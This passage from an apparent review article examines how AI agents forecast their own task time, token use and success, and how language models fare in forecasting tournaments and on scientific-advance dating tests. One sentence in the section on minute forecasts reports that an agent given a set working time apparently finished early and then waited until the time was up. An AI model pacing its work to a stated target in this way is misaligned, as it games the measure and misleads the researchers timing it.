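The averages matter more than whether the errors match on single tasks. If a task looks simple but involves a hidden, difficult fault in the code, the developers and the model will both underestimate it because neither could see the fault. Their errors would then agree even if the model had copied nothing. A tester could also ask the model how long a team would estimate for each task and how long the work would actually take. Identical answers would suggest that the model does not separate plans from outcomes. If the second answer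 were longer by about the usual overrun, the model would be accounting for past overruns without being reminded of them.

The JIRA results fit the second row of the table best. Claude's estimates were bunched towards the middle, as expected from a model that saw only a title and a description, and they did not tend to be too short. Copying remains possible if the developers on those projects also tended to overestimate, as the students in Roy and colleagues' experiment did for the shorter of their two tasks. Large projects would be a better test for copying, because their official plans are usually too short and a model that repeated them would predict completion too early by a known amount.

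## Do AI agents underestimate their own work?

The students in Buehler and colleagues' thesis study forecast their own work, and researchers have now asked AI agents to do the same. Agents are language models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. They usually overestimate how many minutes a task will take, which is the reverse of the planning fallacy, but they usually underestimate how much text they will have to process along the way.

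The students had to fit their theses around other courses and interruptions, but an agent starts at once and works straight through, so its forecast covers only working time. People's estimates of working time are sometimes too long and sometimes too short, as Roy and colleagues found with short paper tasks.

### Forecasts in minutes

The largest test, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), used 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to rebuilding a program from scratch. It asked three agents how long each task would take them, and timed them doing the task in a separate session with no time limit.

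Separate sessions matter because an agent that had just estimated a time might pace its work to match. In another experiment, where the instructions set a working time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended 63 percent of its runs within 5 percent of that time. In some runs it appeared to finish early and then waited until the time was up.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too long | Average forecast ÷ actual time | Typical miss in either direction | Median forecast | Median actual time |
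|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 times | 15 min | 6 min |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 times | 15 min | 10 min |
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 times | 15 min | 13 min |

The averages are geometric means, so a forecast of twice the actual time and a forecast of half the actual time cancel out. This is why Fable's forecasts were too long by a factor of only 1.3 on average, although a typical one missed by a factor of 2.6. As slip ratios, the averages are about 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, while the infrastructure projects described earlier mostly had ratios above 1.

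An agent could get such averages by naming the same time for every task. To check for this, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the forecasts and the actual times:

log(forecast) = α + β × log(actual time) + error

The slope, β, measures how quickly forecasts grow as tasks get longer. Suppose one task takes 5 minutes and another takes 50. If the slope is 1, the forecast for the second task is ten times the forecast for the first, and if it is 0, the two forecasts are the same. An agent can have a slope of 1 and still be inaccurate, for example if it always forecasts three times the true duration.

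The slopes were 0.89 for Fable and Sol and 1.12 for Astra. In the example, Fable and Sol would forecast about 8 times as long for the longer task as for the shorter one, and Astra about 13 times as long. So all three agents could tell long tasks from short ones, and Sol's error was larger mainly because its forecasts were about three times too long regardless of task length.

In a preliminary study, two earlier agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did much worse at this. They had to rebuild programs and write their forecast as the first line of their output. Their slopes were only 0.24 and 0.19, because both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most programs. Opus happened to take 85 minutes on average, so 64 percent of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, so its forecasts were about four times too long, and only 1 percent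 were within a factor of 1.5.

In another preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave agents the program's documentation, and then also tools to explore it, before asking for a forecast. The extra information did not consistently reduce either model's error, and Sol's forecasts got longer as it received more. People's forecasts, by contrast, tend to get shorter when they have more detail about a project.

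The actual times also depend on how fast the provider's computers run the model. If the same work had taken Sol three times as long on slower machines, its forecasts would have been about right on average. An agent's average error in minutes therefore depends partly on hardware, which has no equivalent in the experiments on students.

### Very short tasks and slower models

Garikaparthi used 68 much shorter tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a document, most of which took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median forecast was about six times too long, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Two small open models, run on Garikaparthi's own machines, underestimated how long they would take. OLMo3-7B's median forecast was 55 percent of the actual time, and Qwen3-8B's was 78 percent.

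OLMo's forecasts were 1.8 times the actual time for easy tasks but only 0.39 times for the hardest. The forecasts had no significant correlation with the actual times, so this pattern may come from guessing with little information rather than from a planning fallacy confined to difficult work. The same may be true of Claude's estimates for the JIRA tasks.

Garikaparthi also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. GPT-5's median forecast was 7.8 times the actual time at its minimal reasoning setting and 3.8 times at its high setting. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to the work taking longer, which brought the actual times closer to the model's human-scale forecasts. Qwen wrote three to five times as much text in its reasoning mode, and its median forecast fell from 78 to 59 percent of the actual time. Its forecasts seem to have increased too, but by less than the time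 the extra reasoning took.

In a small test, GPT-5 and GPT-4o forecast how long they would take to do six multi-step jobs, such as building a web page or repairing a program. GPT-5 completed all six in 41 to 75 seconds each, and its forecasts were 6 to 26 times too long. GPT-4o failed at four of them after running for just over ten minutes on each, and it had underestimated the time for three of those four. The four running times were within seven seconds of each other, which suggests that a time limit ended the runs.

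When Garikaparthi asked GPT-5 and GPT-4o how long they had just taken on a task, they also overestimated, whereas people may remember tasks as shorter than they were. GPT-4o, for example, estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8. Models have no internal clock, and agents also tend to fail to account for the time that passes between a user's messages.

### Forecasts of tokens and other resources

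In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell how much more they will need to spend to finish a task. They used five models in four environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that require searching for documents, faults in real software, and a simulated warehouse business. The budget for the first three was in tokens, the words or parts of words that models read and write and that providers usually charge for. The warehouse budget was in money, weeks and storage space.

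Lin and colleagues recorded everything an agent did during a task. They then showed the same model the record up to each turn, along with how much it had spent so far. The model had to give a range for the remaining cost or say that the task could no longer succeed within the budget.

In all 20 pairings of model and environment, the range was too low more often than too high, though these counts don't measure the size of the errors. Even the most reliable ranges, Gemini 3.1 Pro's in the warehouse environment, contained the true figure only about half the time in cases where success was possible.

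Counting every estimate equally may exaggerate the bias. A run of 30 turns supplies 29 estimates and a run of 5 turns only 4, so the count gives more weight to runs that turned out long, which even an unbiased forecaster would tend to underestimate. Lin and colleagues sampled the software runs to limit this problem, and it doesn't arise in the warehouse, where every run had 12 turns. In their pilot on the puzzle and search tasks, which included a single estimate at the start of each run, all five models' starting estimates were too low more often than too high.

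Agents were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Even so, stopping each run when the model first declared failure would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have cut success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

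Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models to estimate how many tokens they would need to fix each of 500 software bugs. The models gave estimates only before starting the work. They could look through the code first, and then had to divide the job into stages and estimate the total. All eight usually underestimated their token use, and the correlation between forecast and actual use was never above 0.39.

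The bias was largest for the tokens an agent reads. The agent rereads the whole session history at every step, so the total can reach millions even when the agent writes little. The total is hard to predict partly because it varies between runs. When the same model attempted the same task four times, its most expensive run cost about twice as much as its cheapest.

### Why the direction of the error changes

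The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | What the agent forecast | When | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | Minutes | Before starting | Too long |
| Garikaparthi | Seconds | Before starting | Too long for GPT models, too short for small open models |
| Bai and colleagues | Tokens | Before starting | Too low |
| Lin and colleagues | Tokens, or money, weeks and storage | Before starting and midway | Too low |

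The timing of the forecast, whether before the work or midway through it, can't alone explain the difference. Researchers found that forecasts of token use were too low even when made before the work began.

The unit is a more likely cause, but the evidence for it is indirect. The token studies and the time studies used different models, tasks and instructions, and none of the four had the same agent forecast both minutes and tokens for the same task. The warehouse results also show that low forecasts are not limited to tokens.

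One way to reconcile the results is to treat the time a task takes as the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. Suppose an agent forecasts 10 minutes because it expects 10 steps of one minute each. It actually needs 20 steps, but each takes 10 seconds, so it finishes in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. It predicted half the steps it needed, but its forecast was three times the actual time. An agent could therefore leave the same things out of its plan as a person does and still overestimate the time, because it works quickly. This is conjecture, but it has some support. Bai and colleagues found that in expensive runs agents returned to the same files and edited them again far more often, and a plan made in advance could easily omit such repetition.

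On this account, the agent's estimate of its time per step is too long because it comes from human work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko partly tested this in 4,100 fresh sessions by varying whose time they asked about. An earlier version of Fable forecast about four times as long for a skilled human professional as for itself, and Sol about three times as long. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the forecasts by only about 10 percent, so the gap is much larger than the effect of a small wording change.

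These agents were therefore not just repeating human durations. They expected to be about ten times faster than a person on the longest tasks, but no faster on short ones. In one extreme case, rebuilding a program called LuaJIT, Fable forecast 8 hours for itself and 4,000 for a human. The forecasts for short tasks fit the large overestimates that Garikaparthi found in different models on tasks lasting seconds.

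GPT-5 also seems to judge duration by how hard a task looks. Garikaparthi chose 11 pairs in which the task with the harder label was the quicker one, and GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task in only two of them. Random guessing would do that badly about 3 percent of the time. But many of the pairs differed by only a second or two, and 11 pairs is a small sample. Nobody in these studies changed the training text to test whether the human durations in it cause the error.

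Task length seems to matter less among current agents. With a slope of 0.89, an agent's overestimate would shrink by about 40 percent from a 1-minute task to a 100-minute one. With Astra's slope of 1.12, it would grow by about three quarters. Length may still explain part of the gap between Garikaparthi's sixfold error and the smaller errors in *AgentTime*, but the models also differed, so the comparison can't show whether it does.

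The effect of the agent's own speed has better support, because Garikaparthi varied the amount of reasoning while keeping the model and tasks the same. The forecasts changed less than the running time did. An agent that doesn't allow for its own speed will overestimate its running time when it works fast and underestimate it when it works slowly, even if it is neither pessimistic nor optimistic.

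### Do agents overrate their chance of success?

Agents look more like people when predicting whether they will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, although the gap was smaller in more capable Claude models.

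Another experiment tested whether experience helps. A model received nine job offers in a row, each for a programming task it had a 50 percent chance of solving. It gained a dollar for each success, lost a dollar for each failure and could decline any offer. Earlier offers and results stayed in its context. Even after eight offers, every model still predicted a success rate above 50 percent. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became more cautious and earned much more as a result, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even.

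This resembles the second condition for the planning fallacy, that the error persists even when the forecaster has a record of past tasks, but here the record covered success rather than time or cost. The studies of token forecasts don't meet the condition because they didn't show the agents how many tokens a set of similar tasks had used in total. Lin and colleagues' models saw only how many tokens the current task had used so far.

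On harder software tasks the gap was larger. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks, and then asked another copy of the same model to inspect each finished solution and estimate the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
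| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

GPT-5.2 Codex was about as overconfident that its code worked as the students were that they would meet their predicted dates. The match is probably a coincidence, since these are different kinds of judgment. Gemini was even more confident when it judged the tasks before any work had begun, with an average estimate of 99 percent.

Confidence can rise or fall during a task. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the copies grew less confident as they read further into a run. Claude's average estimate of success fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. But confidence fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the drop was little use as a warning. Barkan and colleagues used a different set of software tasks and questioned the working agent itself after every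 step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The studies don't show whether the tasks, the models or the way of asking caused the difference.

In the preliminary work for *AgentTime*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored their own finished programs about 20 percentage points too high on average, while Claude Opus 5 usually scored its programs too low, typically by more than 10 points.

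Agents that overrate their chance of success could also underestimate how many tokens they will use. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved, apparently because they kept exploring and retrying. An agent that expects its first approach to work would leave this extra work out of its forecast. This explanation is still conjecture, but comparing forecast errors on solved and unsolved tasks would test it.

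## Do models expect scheduled events to happen too soon?

Unlike the agents' own tasks, a rocket launch or a product release also depends on suppliers, regulators and weather. Most of the evidence on such events comes from deadline questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from 12 December 2023: will SpaceX launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024?

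A forecaster who gives an event a 70 percent chance of happening by a deadline puts the other 30 percent on later dates or on the event never happening. One such forecast can't be right or wrong by itself, but if a model gives 70 percent to many launches and only half of them happen in time, its forecasts put launches too early.

In 2024, a team of AI forecasters gave events too high a probability of happening by their deadlines. But the questions covered many subjects, and no one seems to have published a measurement of this kind for launches, missions or construction projects alone.

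### The bias towards yes in 2024

Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds tournaments in which AI forecasting programs, called bots, compete with each other and with ten professional forecasters. The first ran in the third quarter of 2024, with 55 bots and only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus compared the median forecast of nine leading bots with the professionals' median on 113 questions.

When the bot team gave events a 29 percent chance, they happened 12 percent of the time. The team's forecasts were generally too high. On the five questions where it did worst against the professionals, it gave probabilities of 70 to 75 percent, and none of the events happened. The professionals were more accurate at the low end. Their lowest fifth of forecasts averaged 2 percent, and none of those events happened.

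A simple model converts these percentages into waiting times. Suppose that an event has the same chance of happening each day until it happens. The probability P that it happens within t days is then

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the daily rate. The average wait is 1/λ, so

average wait = t / (−ln(1 − P))

With a deadline 90 days away, a 29 percent probability implies an average wait of 263 days, and a 12 percent probability implies 704 days. The bot team therefore expected the event about 2.7 times too soon. This ratio, ln 0.71 divided by ln 0.88, is the same for any deadline.

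A constant daily chance suits an earthquake better than a rocket launch, which is more likely around its planned date than long before it. Suppose instead that the possible launch dates form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 days. A 12 percent chance of a launch within 90 days then puts the expected launch at about day 160, and a 29 percent chance puts it at about day 123. The forecast is 37 days too early, which makes the expected wait too short by a factor of only 1.3. The same two percentages can therefore imply a very large schedule error or a modest one, depending on the assumed distribution of launch dates.

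### Why the 2024 result is only suggestive

Many tournament questions weren't about schedules. One was whether the total value of all cryptocurrencies would exceed $1.5 trillion on 29 September 2024. That doesn't depend on anyone finishing anything, so giving it too high a probability doesn't show that a model expects projects to finish early.

Some of the bias seems to come from giving too much probability to whatever event a question describes. Metaculus tested this by splitting some events into two parts that could not both happen. For example, a value above $1.5 trillion must be either above $2 trillion or between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, so the probabilities of the two parts should add up to the probability of the whole. On average, the bot team's probabilities for the parts added up to 24 percent more than its probability for the whole, compared with 2 percent more for the professionals.

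A tester could separate a bias towards yes from a belief about time by asking each question both ways. If a model gives 60 percent to "the rocket will launch by June" and 55 percent to "the rocket will not launch by June", the total of 115 percent shows a bias towards yes. A model whose two answers add up to 100 percent could still expect the launch too soon, and that error would come from its belief about the schedule.

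Caution could produce a similar pattern. The bots' forecasts stayed closer to 50 percent than the professionals' did, and a forecaster who does this will overestimate the chance of unlikely events even without expecting them to happen early. Metaculus said in its report on the next tournament that the 2024 team had appeared underconfident, meaning its forecasts were not extreme enough.

The sample was also small. The 29 percent figure covers about a fifth of the questions, perhaps 25 of them, so 12 percent would be about three events. If the true chance had been 29 percent, three or fewer of 25 independent events would have happened about 4 percent of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But the size of the bias, and therefore the factor of 2.7, is very uncertain.

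### Has the bias persisted?

The best bot in the last quarter of 2024 was well calibrated. Its worst errors compared with the professionals were underestimates. It gave 23 percent or less to five events that all happened. Phil Godzin, a software engineer, built the bot with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He told the models that 35 percent of the site's questions resolve yes and that they had been overconfident in the past. He also had the bot answer related questions together to keep its probabilities consistent.

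Godzin had in effect given the models an outside view, though one that covered every kind of question. The result suggests that the bias is easy to correct, but it doesn't show that the models no longer had it. Metaculus also singled out this bot because it had done best on other questions, so its calibration may not be typical.

The tournament results for 2025 and 2026 mainly measure accuracy, which doesn't show the direction of errors. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 Metaculus analyses and about 80 outside sources, provides some indirect evidence. It reports that a statistical correction made the bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 significantly more accurate, so those forecasts were still miscalibrated. But such a correction can improve accuracy by making forecasts more or less extreme, not only by removing a bias towards yes.

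Differences between tournaments make the trend harder to judge. Metaculus found that 20 percent of yes-or-no questions resolved yes in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 33 percent in spring 2026. A bot whose forecasts averaged 30 percent in both tournaments would have been 10 points too high in the first and 3 points too low in the second. In both tournaments, Metaculus also told its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. A model that showed no bias under that instruction might still show it when an ordinary user asked about a launch.

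*OptimismBench* (2026), a more recent test outside the tournaments, did find that most models' probability judgments lean toward optimism. Fourteen of the 16 models were optimistic, with scores from 4.2 to 16.6, and the other two, both from Anthropic, were pessimistic, at −5.1 and −7.7. Differences between models accounted for 35 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between subject areas for only 4 percent. When a scenario stated the base rate, which is how often such events happen, every model repeated it exactly and the bias disappeared.

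This doesn't show that models would correct a schedule in the same way, because repeating a stated probability is easier than applying a record of late projects to a new one. Optimism also differs from a bias towards yes. An optimistic model would overestimate the chance of a successful launch and underestimate the chance of an explosion, while a model biased towards yes would overestimate both. Neither seems to make models expect everything too soon, since *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that models predict scientific advances will come later than they do.

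### Models against the best human forecasters

The bots' accuracy is easier to follow than their bias. The tournaments compare the two teams with a head-to-head score. For an event that happens, the score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

A negative average means the professionals were more accurate. The 2024 average of −11.3 means the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 11 percent less probability than the professionals did.

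In *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, Wilson and Bash (2025) reported a much larger gap after the tournaments added numerical and multiple-choice questions. The last column below covers only yes-or-no questions, which include deadline questions.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Yes-or-no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | −11.3 |
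| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | −9.8 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | −14.8 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 | −2.5 |

By spring 2026, the gap between the teams was too small to distinguish from chance over 99 questions. The professionals still did better on 64 percent of them, and nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Most of the leading bots whose makers answered Metaculus's survey used GPT-5.4, and developers have since released stronger models.

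ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters.

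The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had closed that gap by July 2026. Cassi AI's system came closest to the superforecasters overall and ranked above their median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 41 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

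Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* because the human forecasts all come from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The humans and the AI systems therefore answered different questions, and the ranking relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the scoring code, also counts only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters, which carry as much weight as their 521 questions generated from data.

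Those data questions cover topics like armed conflict, economic statistics and share prices, so few of them involve projects that somebody has to finish. The market questions could include launches and product releases, but the overall scores don't separate these from elections or wars.

### How a good score can hide a schedule bias

A model could match superforecasters on the Brier score and still expect many events too soon. For a group of events that all receive the probability p and happen with frequency q, the average score is

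q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part remains even when the forecaster gives the group the right probability. The second part is the penalty for bias. With p = 0.29 and q = 0.12, the penalty is 0.17², or about 0.029. If one question in five had this bias and the rest had none, the overall score would rise by only about 0.006, less than a third of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025. But if each event had a constant daily chance of happening, the events in the biased fifth would take, on average, 2.7 times as long as the model expected.

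A model with no bias can also score poorly because it doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. In the last quarter of 2024, Godzin's bot and the professionals were both well calibrated, but the professionals' forecasts averaged 44 points higher for events that happened than for those that didn't, compared with only 26 points for the bot's. If the bot forecast launches, the same weakness would lead it to misjudge which ones would slip, rather than to forecast all of them too soon.

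### Questions that ask for a date

A model gives more direct evidence when it names a date, because the tester can compute how early or late the date was. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, collected a set of Metaculus questions, 139 of which call for a date. One example is when SpaceX's Starship will reach orbit.

The study tested 13 models, the newest of which was a small open model with a training cutoff of December 2023. Each model was given only questions from after its cutoff, to keep the answers out of its training text. This left 26 date questions for the oldest models and 4 for the newest.

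Yuan and colleagues scored each date with the formula

error = 2 / (1 + e^(−α|D|)) − 1

where D is the number of days between the predicted and actual dates, and α controls how quickly the penalty grows. A perfect date scores 0, and very large errors approach 1. Twelve of the 13 models had average errors between 0.97 and 1.00, so their dates were very far off. The exception scored 0.87, on four questions.

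The formula uses only the size of D, so a date a year too early scores the same as one a year too late. Yuan and colleagues don't report signed errors, so we can't tell from their results whether the models expected events too soon. The formula also compresses large errors so much that a model whose dates were all two years off could score almost the same as one whose dates were all ten years off. Even with signed errors, we could learn little about current models, because the models tested are too old and inaccurate.

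### Launches, missions and completed projects

The most useful test would compare a model with human forecasters and with a simple rule on the same scheduled events. The rule would multiply the announced remaining time by a typical slip ratio, or use the whole distribution of ratios to estimate the chance of meeting a deadline. For the 60-month nuclear waste store, the rule would give a 20 percent chance of finishing within 72 months. If a model gave many such projects a 50 percent chance and about 20 percent of them finished in time, the rule would have been more accurate.

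No published comparison of this kind seems to exist. Metaculus tournaments cover space and technology, but Metaculus mainly reports scores by question type. There is even less evidence on how well models forecast projects inside companies, where much of the useful information is private. *AI Forecasting in 2026* found no study that tested models on an organisation's internal questions, such as whether a project would finish on time.

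Metaculus' *When will the following vehicles launch into orbit?* asked human forecasters about six launch vehicles. One launched on 8 January 2024, nine days before the forecasters' median date of 17 January. They gave a 50% chance to a launch between 27 December and 21 March. A model could have answered the same question on the same day, and a tester who also knew the operator's target date could have applied the slip-ratio rule.

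But the whole question can supply at most six results, and one nine-day error can't establish a general tendency. Suppose a model gives launches an average probability of 29 percent and 12 percent of them happen in time. A test would need about 47 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even this large bias at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the average probability were 50 percent and 40 percent of the launches happened in time, the test would need about 190 questions.

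Questions that ask for a date need a smaller sample, because each answer gives more information. If a model's predicted waits are too short by a factor of 1.4 on average, and individual predictions typically vary around that average by a factor of two, about 33 questions would be enough. That is still more than any model answered in Yuan and colleagues' test. Launches are also often not independent, because a fault that grounds one rocket can delay every mission booked on it. Ten late missions may then provide little more evidence than one.

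Deadline questions can also bias a test, because a question about a launch by 2030 can resolve yes in 2026 but normally can't resolve no until 2030. A test that counts every question resolved so far will therefore include too many early launches. This selection by occurrence makes sound forecasts look too late. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found that just 35 such questions among 2,018 raised the share of events that happened, relative to what the forecasts implied, by about 1.5 percentage points. Leaving out every question whose deadline hasn't passed removes the bias, but it further reduces the already small number of launch questions.

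## Why do models date scientific advances too late?

Most discoveries have no announced target date, so a model asked when one will happen has no official date to repeat. In the main test of such forecasts, all six models gave dates that were too late on average, which is the opposite of the planning fallacy. But the test used only advances that had already happened, and even a perfect forecaster can look late on a set chosen that way.

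### The test

*Forecasting Scientific Progress with Artificial Intelligence* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a set of questions built from 4,760 scientific advances dated between January 2024 and March 2026. Most of the advances came from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The rest were widely shared AI papers and record scores on AI benchmarks.

GPT-4o turned each paper's abstract into questions, leaving out the names of new methods so that a model could not recognise the paper from them. Grok-3 then checked the questions against the abstracts. About two-fifths of the date questions failed these checks, which left 2,755.

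A date question describes a result and asks for the month and year when someone will achieve it. The results are often precise. One *Nature* paper from October 2025 reported thin films that block about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference when one micrometre thick and about 80 decibels at 1.9 micrometres.

Wu and colleagues scored each date with the formula

score = e^(−0.1d)

where d is the number of months between the predicted and actual dates. The right month scores 1, a miss of 7 months scores 0.50, a miss of a year scores 0.30 and a miss of two years scores 0.09. Early and late misses of the same size score the same, as they did in Yuan and colleagues' test, but this time the researchers also reported signed errors:

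| Model | Training cutoff | Average predicted date | Median signed error | Within 12 months | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | Dec 2023 | Jul 2025 | +4 months | 75% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Jul 2024 | Aug 2026 | +13 months | 48% | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 2025 | Aug 2026 | +14 months | 33% | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Jun 2024 | Jun 2027 | +15 months | 43% | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jan 2025 | Jun 2026 | +17 months | 31% | 0.24 |
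| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Feb 2028 | +26 months | 26% | 0.18 |

The true dates averaged February 2025. The newest of these models came out in March 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

### Favoured dates

LLaMA 3.3 had by far the best date score, although it was among the weakest models on CUSP's other tasks. Knowledge of science probably contributed little to this score. Many of the models gave certain dates repeatedly, and LLaMA did this most, with a dense cluster of answers around mid-2025.

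If the advances were spread evenly over the 27 months, a program that answered "July 2025" to every question would score 0.52, and 78 percent of its answers would fall within a year of the true date. LLaMA did about as well, with a score of 0.50 and 75 percent of its answers within a year.

A program that always answered "February 2025", the true average, would do better still, with a score of about 0.55, and would beat all six models. This comparison is unfair because the average depends on when the researchers started and stopped collecting advances, and a forecaster in 2023 could not have known that the set would end in March 2026. A model could also lose to this program and still know something about timing. For example, it could put every advance in the right order but score badly because all its dates were 14 months late. The score would miss this knowledge, but a correlation between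 predicted and actual dates would reveal it.

Favoured dates may also explain why models scored higher on advances made after their training cutoff than on earlier ones, even though their training text could have covered the earlier ones. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.15 on advances before its cutoff and 0.33 on those after it, and GPT-OSS scored 0.13 and 0.34. Wu and colleagues attribute part of this difference to clustering. A model that keeps naming a date after its cutoff will be closer to later advances than to earlier ones.

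The wording of the questions may also have pushed the dates later. One example from CUSP asks "by which date in the future" an AI system will reach a certain score. In a random sample of 500 advances, about three-quarters came before GPT-5.4's cutoff of August 2025. If GPT-5.4 didn't recall a paper and took its cutoff as the present, the earliest future month it could name was September 2025. Even if it expected every result that month, its dates would be about 10 months late on average for advances spread evenly from January 2024 to August 2025.

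### What search added

Wu and colleagues used the same sample of 500 advances to find out whether more information would help. Four models answered the questions without search, with search limited to material from before the training cutoff, and with unlimited search. For three of them, the researchers could compare advances from before and after the cutoff:

| Model | Advances | No search | Limited search | Unlimited search |
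|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Before cutoff | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | After cutoff | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Before cutoff | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek R1 | After cutoff | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Before cutoff | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | After cutoff | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Limited search helped a great deal with advances from before the cutoff, but those searches could return the paper itself, so the model could look up the answer. The gains on later advances are a better measure of forecasting, and they were small, ranging from 0.01 for Claude to about 0.09 for DeepSeek R1. Only DeepSeek's gain was statistically significant.

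All 500 advances came after GPT-4o's cutoff, and it gained more from limited search, which raised its score from 0.18 to 0.38 and cut its average miss from 34 months to 21. Some of that gain may not be genuine, because search engines are bad at keeping later information out. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that a search restricted by date can return pages updated after that date and can rank old pages by what became important later. When they searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

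Leaks of this kind would make limited search look more useful than it is, so they can't explain why GPT-5.4 and Claude gained so little. The results with search also show only how far off the dates were, so it isn't clear whether the remaining errors were still mostly too late.

### Why a perfect forecaster would look late

CUSP is built from published papers, so every advance in it had happened by March 2026. It can't include the many other results that someone could have asked about in January 2024 but that will arrive in 2029 or never. The problem affects other tests too. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), which scores a model's research ideas by their similarity to later papers, notes that an original idea can score poorly just because nobody has pursued it yet.

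To calculate the effect of this selection by occurrence, suppose that a kind of advance takes 36 months on average from January 2024 and has the same chance of arriving in every month until it does. The chance that it takes longer than t months is then e^(−t/36).

Now imagine a forecaster who knows this exactly and names the median date for every advance. The median m satisfies e^(−m/36) = 1/2, so

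m = 36 × ln 2 = 25 months

In the long run, half the advances will arrive before this date and half after it, so the forecasts lean neither way.

A tester comes along after 27 months and collects the advances that have happened. These make up 1 − e^(−27/36), or 52.76 percent, of the total. The rest are still to come, and because the monthly chance never changes, they will take another 36 months on average, or 63 in all. If A is the average wait for the advances in the tester's collection, the overall average must be

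36 = 0.5276 × A + 0.4724 × 63

which gives A = 11.8 months. The forecaster said 25 months, and the advances in the collection took 11.8, so the forecasts look 13 months too late. About 95 percent of them fall after the event they were meant to predict. Nothing is wrong with the forecasts. The tester has left out the 47 percent of advances that took longest.

In general, if the average wait is μ and the tester collects for w months, the advances in the collection took an average of

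A = μ − w / (e^(w/μ) − 1)

Slower kinds of advance produce a much larger illusion, as these figures for a 27-month collection show:

| Average wait | Perfect forecast (median) | Share that arrived | Average wait of those that arrived | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8.3 months | 89% | 8.8 months | 0.5 months too early |
| 36 months | 25.0 months | 53% | 11.8 months | 13 months too late |
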